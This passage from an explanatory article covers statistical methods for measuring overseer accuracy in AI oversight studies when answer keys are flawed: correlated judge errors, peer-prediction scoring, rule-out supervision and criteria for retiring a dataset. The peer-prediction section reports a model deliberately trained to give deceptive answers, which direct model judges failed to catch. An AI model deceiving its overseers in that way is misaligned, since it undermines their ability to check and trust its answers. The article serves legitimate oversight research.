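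The result depends on the two sources making mistakes independently. If they do, sources with these accuracies would both be wrong on about 15 questions. An overseer's assistant and a second model may have learned the same misconceptions, which would raise that number. The table below holds the true accuracies fixed.

| Questions on which the overseer and second model are both wrong | Estimate for the key (truth 95%) | Estimate for the overseer (truth 90%) | Estimate for the second model (truth 85%) |
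|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 40 | 91.5% | 93.4% | 88.0% |
| 70 | 88.1% | 97.2% | 91.3% |

With only 25 extra mistakes in 1,000 questions shared between the overseer and the second model, she appears more accurate than the key, even though the key is 5 points more accurate than she is. The researchers couldn't detect this error from the data, because the estimates reproduce all three agreement rates exactly in every row. If she shared the key's mistakes instead, the accuracy estimates would be too high for her and the key, and too low for the second model.

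Language models share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges were worth about two independent votes. The study recorded how each judge erred on 1,000 labelled items, simulated panels whose members made those errors independently, and compared the simulated majorities with the real ones, allowing for the difficulty of each item.

Statisticians can build the dependence into their model, but they have to choose what form the dependence takes. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite medical studies in which different choices gave different accuracy estimates, even though every version fitted the data well. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share training data and alignment procedures. The data then yield only a range of possible accuracies, which may be too wide to be useful but doesn't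 overstate how precisely the accuracy is known.

Latent-class models do have one advantage over a majority vote, because they can use the gap between how often a judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small model that accepted about 88% of right answers and 78.6% of wrong ones. A majority vote over its repeated judgements would accept nearly everything. A latent-class model could still use the gap, although a gap this small provides little information about any single answer.

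Known-answer items can supply some of the missing information if they resemble the questions in the study. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when a model judges AI agents, its error rates may not carry over from one agent to another. It recommends correcting for those errors only where the calibration data cover the case, and otherwise reporting a set of possible results. By the same reasoning, error rates from easy known-answer items are a poor guide to how an adjudicator performs on hard questions.

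The difference between two conditions may be easier to estimate than the accuracy of either, and a pathology study offers some support for this. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, Olayinka (2026) estimated how often a fixed AI system would agree with a new human reader about cell nuclei. The readers had marked the images both with and without suggestions from another algorithm. Estimated agreement in the unaided condition ranged from 42% to 65% depending on the statistical assumptions, but the estimated difference between the conditions stayed near zero in many analyses.

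The simulations in that study also showed that this stability breaks down when the dependence between people and the AI differs between conditions. That dependence almost certainly differs in a sandwiching study, since one group consults a model and the other doesn't.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction gives up on measuring accuracy and instead scores each answer by how well it helps someone predict other people's answers. The method comes from economics, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A separate model, the predictor, estimates the probability of another participant's answer before and after it reads yours. Your score is

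log P(other answer | your answer) − log P(other answer).

If your answer raises the predictor's estimate from 40% to 60%, you score 0.41 (with natural logarithms). If it lowers the estimate to 20%, you score −0.69. An informative answer should usually help, because everyone is responding to the same facts.

Qiu and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by being the only dishonest one if the participants and the predictor hold the same prior beliefs about how people's answers are related. Their second theorem allows those beliefs to differ if there are many participants and predictors drawn from the same varied population. In both cases, honesty is beneficial only if the others are honest too.

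The predictor can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then restored most of its lost accuracy by retraining it with peer-prediction scores from a predictor with 135 million. Models asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the predictor.

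A sandwiching study could use such scores to rank assisted and unassisted overseers without a key, but not to find how many of their answers were right. The theorems also don't cover collusion. Overseers who all repeat the same assistant's answer would predict one another very well, and so score highly, without intending to collude.

An overseer who rightly rejects the key might do badly as well. If three colleagues have accepted the expert's wrong answer, her correct one does little to predict theirs. A written explanation could help, since someone who understands why a wrong answer is tempting can often guess who will choose it. Qiu and colleagues did convert their multiple-choice questions to free-form ones, but they tested only language models, so it isn't known whether a person in her position would score well.

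### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no expert can answer a question, but several can each rule out some answers. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient and still be sure that the heart isn't the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such rejections.

Each option belongs to a different specialist. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer is hers. If she says yes, they have an ordinary label. If she says no, they have ruled out one option. They then calculate *q*, the share of these ruled-out options that the overseer avoided. With *K* options, her accuracy is

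(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

On a question with four options, an overseer who answers wrongly has a one-in-three chance of picking the option the specialist ruled out. If she picks ruled-out options 4% of the time, she must be wrong about 12% of the time, so her accuracy is 88%. The formula gives the same figure: 3 × 0.96 − 2 = 0.88.

This multiplication by three also magnifies noise. At 90% accuracy and four options, researchers need about 3.2 times as many rulings as ordinary labels for an equally precise estimate. This ratio grows with the number of options. On a set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, an estimate from rulings alone put a model's accuracy at 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

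The specialists' mistakes are also magnified. If 2% of their rulings wrongly exclude the correct option, an overseer who is 90% accurate will appear to be only about 85% accurate. That gap is larger than some of the effects a sandwiching study might look for.

Yin and colleagues found that combining rulings with a smaller number of ordinary labels usually gave more stable estimates than either alone. On a medical exam, their combined estimate for a small OpenAI model was 91.9%, against 92.7% with every label. However, they generated the rulings from existing answer keys, without specialists, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but can't show whether specialists are more reliable at rejecting options than at choosing the right one.

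The method fits diagnosis better than most subjects because it needs answer options that correspond to different fields of expertise. In a physics question that offers four values for the tension in a rope, for example, all four options fall within the same field.

### When to stop using a dataset

A dataset no longer supports a claim about oversight when the share of keys that could plausibly be wrong is as large as the difference being measured. This is because the bias in the measured benefit equals the error rate *e* times a number that depends on how often each group repeats the key's mistakes. That number was 0.5 in the first invented study and −0.7 in the version where the assistant had learned the key's errors. Its size can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if one group repeats every mistake in the key and the other answers all those questions correctly.

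If the measured difference is more than twice *e*, wrong keys can't have reversed it. If it is between *e* and twice *e*, only an extreme pattern of errors could have reversed it, and researchers should adjudicate before they report the size of the effect. If it is *e* or less, they should not claim a difference without new evidence about who was right. They also need to allow for sampling error, which this rule leaves out.

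The value of *e* should be the highest plausible one. If experts check 100 random questions and find three wrong keys, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, so *e* is 8.5% and a difference of 5 points is too small to pass. When an audit doesn't separate wrong keys from ambiguous questions, counting both is safer.

| Study | Difference measured | Faults in the reference | Does the claim survive? |
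|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, assisted against unassisted people on MMLU | 18 points | 1.4% wrong keys, 6.5% flawed questions | Yes |
| Baltay and colleagues, knee X-rays with and without a model | 4.9 points | A second panel reversed 10% of labels and couldn't classify 46% | No |
| Stinard, a system that answers questions from patient records | 39.5 points | 56% of reference answers defective | No |

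The last case is a software test in which a program, rather than experts, wrote most of the key. Stinard (2026) reports in *ClinicalBench* that automatic keyword scoring gave the system a 39.5-point lead over the same language model without access to the records. Two outside physicians, who didn't know which system produced which answer, put the lead at 22.0 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 31.5). They judged only 50 questions, while the automatic score covered 362, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The lead was probably real, but scoring against the faulty key could not have established it.

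A dataset can pass the rule for one claim and fail it for another. Suppose a current model working alone scores 96% on MMLU and people who use it score 97%. That one-point gain is smaller than the estimated 1.42% of questions with a wrong answer in the key, so MMLU could not show that the people had added anything.

A simulation in medical imaging suggests that a bad enough reference can be worse than none. Liu and Jha (2026), in *Comparing evaluation of quantitative imaging methods using reference standards vs. regression-without-truth-based technique*, ranked three hypothetical ways of measuring a quantity from scans. Comparing each method with a fairly accurate reference gave a better ranking than a statistical technique that used no reference, but the technique did better once the reference was noisy enough. The simulated data met all of the technique's assumptions, so in practice the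 reference may have to be much noisier before the technique does better, if it ever does.

If a study fails the rule, researchers can recheck the key, for example with Audit-then-Score, and apply the rule again to the remaining errors. In the invented study, adjudicators reduced the number of wrong answers in the key from 60 to about 26, which lowered the smallest difference that the 1,000 questions can support from 6 points to about 2.6.
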